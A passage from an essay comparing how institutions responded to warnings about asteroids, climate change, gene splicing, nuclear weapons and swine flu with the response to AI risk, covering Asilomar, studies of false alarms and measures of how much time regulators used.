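Biologists responded much faster. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning an experiment that could put DNA from a monkey virus linked to cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might infect laboratory workers, and Berg postponed the experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

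In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. Many protested, but all complied. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines that required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous experiments and, for some experiments, bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

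Congress never passed a law regulating the research, but NIH funded most of it and could withhold grants. Scientists also had reason to fear stricter rules. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). By 1978 NIH was funding experiments to test whether the altered bacteria could cause tumours. The feared dangers did not appear, and NIH relaxed the rules.

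In *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) compared this episode with work on AI safety. She found the two debates about equally speculative, since the biologists also lacked data and argued from intuition and imagined scenarios. However, the biologists who called for restraint were among the most eminent in their field, whereas in 2015 AI researchers seldom led efforts to reduce AI risk. The biologists did not all agree. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but then changed his mind and voted against the Asilomar recommendations.

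### What made the difference

| | Asteroids | Climate change | Gene splicing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable probability | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Agreement among experts | Broad by the 1990s | Broad by the 1990s | Considerable, with eminent dissenters | Divided |
| Visible event | Comet hitting Jupiter | Gradual warming | None | ChatGPT; attacks by AI agents |
| Cost of acting | Millions of dollars a year | Changing how the world gets its energy | A short delay to research | Slower growth, or losing ground to rivals |
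| Whether those warning controlled the technology | No | No | Largely | Partly, since 2023 |

Four cases can't show which of five differences mattered most, but they are evidence against some simple explanations. Officials dealt with gene splicing first and asteroids last, the reverse of what we would expect if they had only been waiting for good evidence. Asteroids were a small risk, though, so a slow response was easier to defend. The median AI researcher put the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years at 5%, which is 50 times the chance of a large asteroid impact in that time. But the AI figure is an opinion, while astronomers could estimate the impact risk by counting craters.

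Ridicule clearly slowed the response to asteroids, which supports the career explanation. The asteroid case gives less support to the idea that private funders keep governments out. In the late 1990s NASA paid only a quarter of the cost of one leading asteroid search, and private donors paid most of the rest, yet NASA expanded its own programme.

The difficulty of acting seems to affect how strong a response is more than when it starts. NASA needed little money and no foreign government's consent to search for asteroids, and it found nearly all the largest ones. Climate policy began sooner after the first warning, but it required much more from industries and voters, and emissions kept rising. Rivalry between countries makes a strong response even harder, as happened with nuclear weapons. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the American proposal of 1946 to put all atomic energy under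 international control. Everyone knew by then what the bomb could do, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. AI is more like climate change and nuclear weapons in this respect than like asteroids, so competition is a good explanation for weak rules.

Control of the technology best explains why the biologists acted quickly. Berg could stop his own experiment, and giving up that work made his warning more credible. A single agency also had the mandate and the money to enforce the rules. The heads of AI companies also control the technology they warn about, but they would lose much more than a few months of research by stopping, and no single funder can make them all stop.

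### Forgotten false alarms

One objection is that the three comparisons are famous because the danger was real or the response was impressive. People forget most warnings that come to nothing. If there were hundreds of these, ignoring unusual warnings might be a sensible habit.

*Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety work, in which people acted long in advance on a new and complicated danger that few eminent scientists took seriously. Its four examples all concern nuclear weapons. Three are efforts by the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and got the British government to keep the patent secret, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells. AI Impacts wanted to know whether such efforts are rare or usually fail, but four examples are too few to tell.

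Better evidence comes from 31 American controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took them from a list another researcher had compiled in the 1970s, checked the warnings a generation later, and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government agents or campaigners. By that test, officials had some reason to discount a magazine article by Bill Joy in 2000, but much less reason to discount the warnings of 2023. However, the list includes only prominent controversies, so it too leaves out forgotten alarms.

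In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated something harmless, and found only four clear false alarms. About a third were real dangers, and for another third the science was still unsettled. These figures don't show how often warnings in general are false, because the study left out alarms that governments had ignored.

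One of the four was swine flu. In January 1976 a new virus, similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, infected soldiers at a US Army base, and one died. Two months later, with unanimous support from the experts he consulted, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until an epidemic appeared. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

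Gene splicing and swine flu drew the fastest responses described here, and both dangers turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of how well an institution responds. It also matters whether the institution can easily change course. NIH could relax its gene-splicing guidelines as evidence came in, but swine flu vaccinations could not be undone.

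### Calendar time or the speed of the danger

Counting years also ignores how much more dangerous some delays are than others. An asteroid is no more likely to hit next year than this year. The chance of a large impact between Watson's warning in 1941 and the law of 2005 was about 0.06%, so the longest delay in the table was also fairly safe. AI, however, became far more capable while governments were still discussing it. The European Union, for example, had to add rules to its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

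A better measure might be the share of the available time that passed before institutions adopted the first binding rule, which came 25 years after 2000. If the danger arrives in 2047, the 2023 survey's main date for machines outperforming people at every task, that share is 53%. It is 83% with Joy's date of 2030 and 22% with 2116, the survey's date for every occupation. None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe, which could come earlier, later or never. If governments had started in 2023 and taken as long as they did over climate change, the first binding rule would have come in 2056, nine years after the survey's main date.

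It is hard to judge the response against the speed at which the danger is approaching, because nobody knows that speed, and it is unfair to judge officials by forecasts they did not have. In 2016 the White House forecast that general AI was very unlikely before 2036. By that forecast, a standing body set up in 2023 was early. But AI researchers sharply shortened their own forecasts in 2023, and after that a government had a much weaker excuse for keeping to its old timetable.
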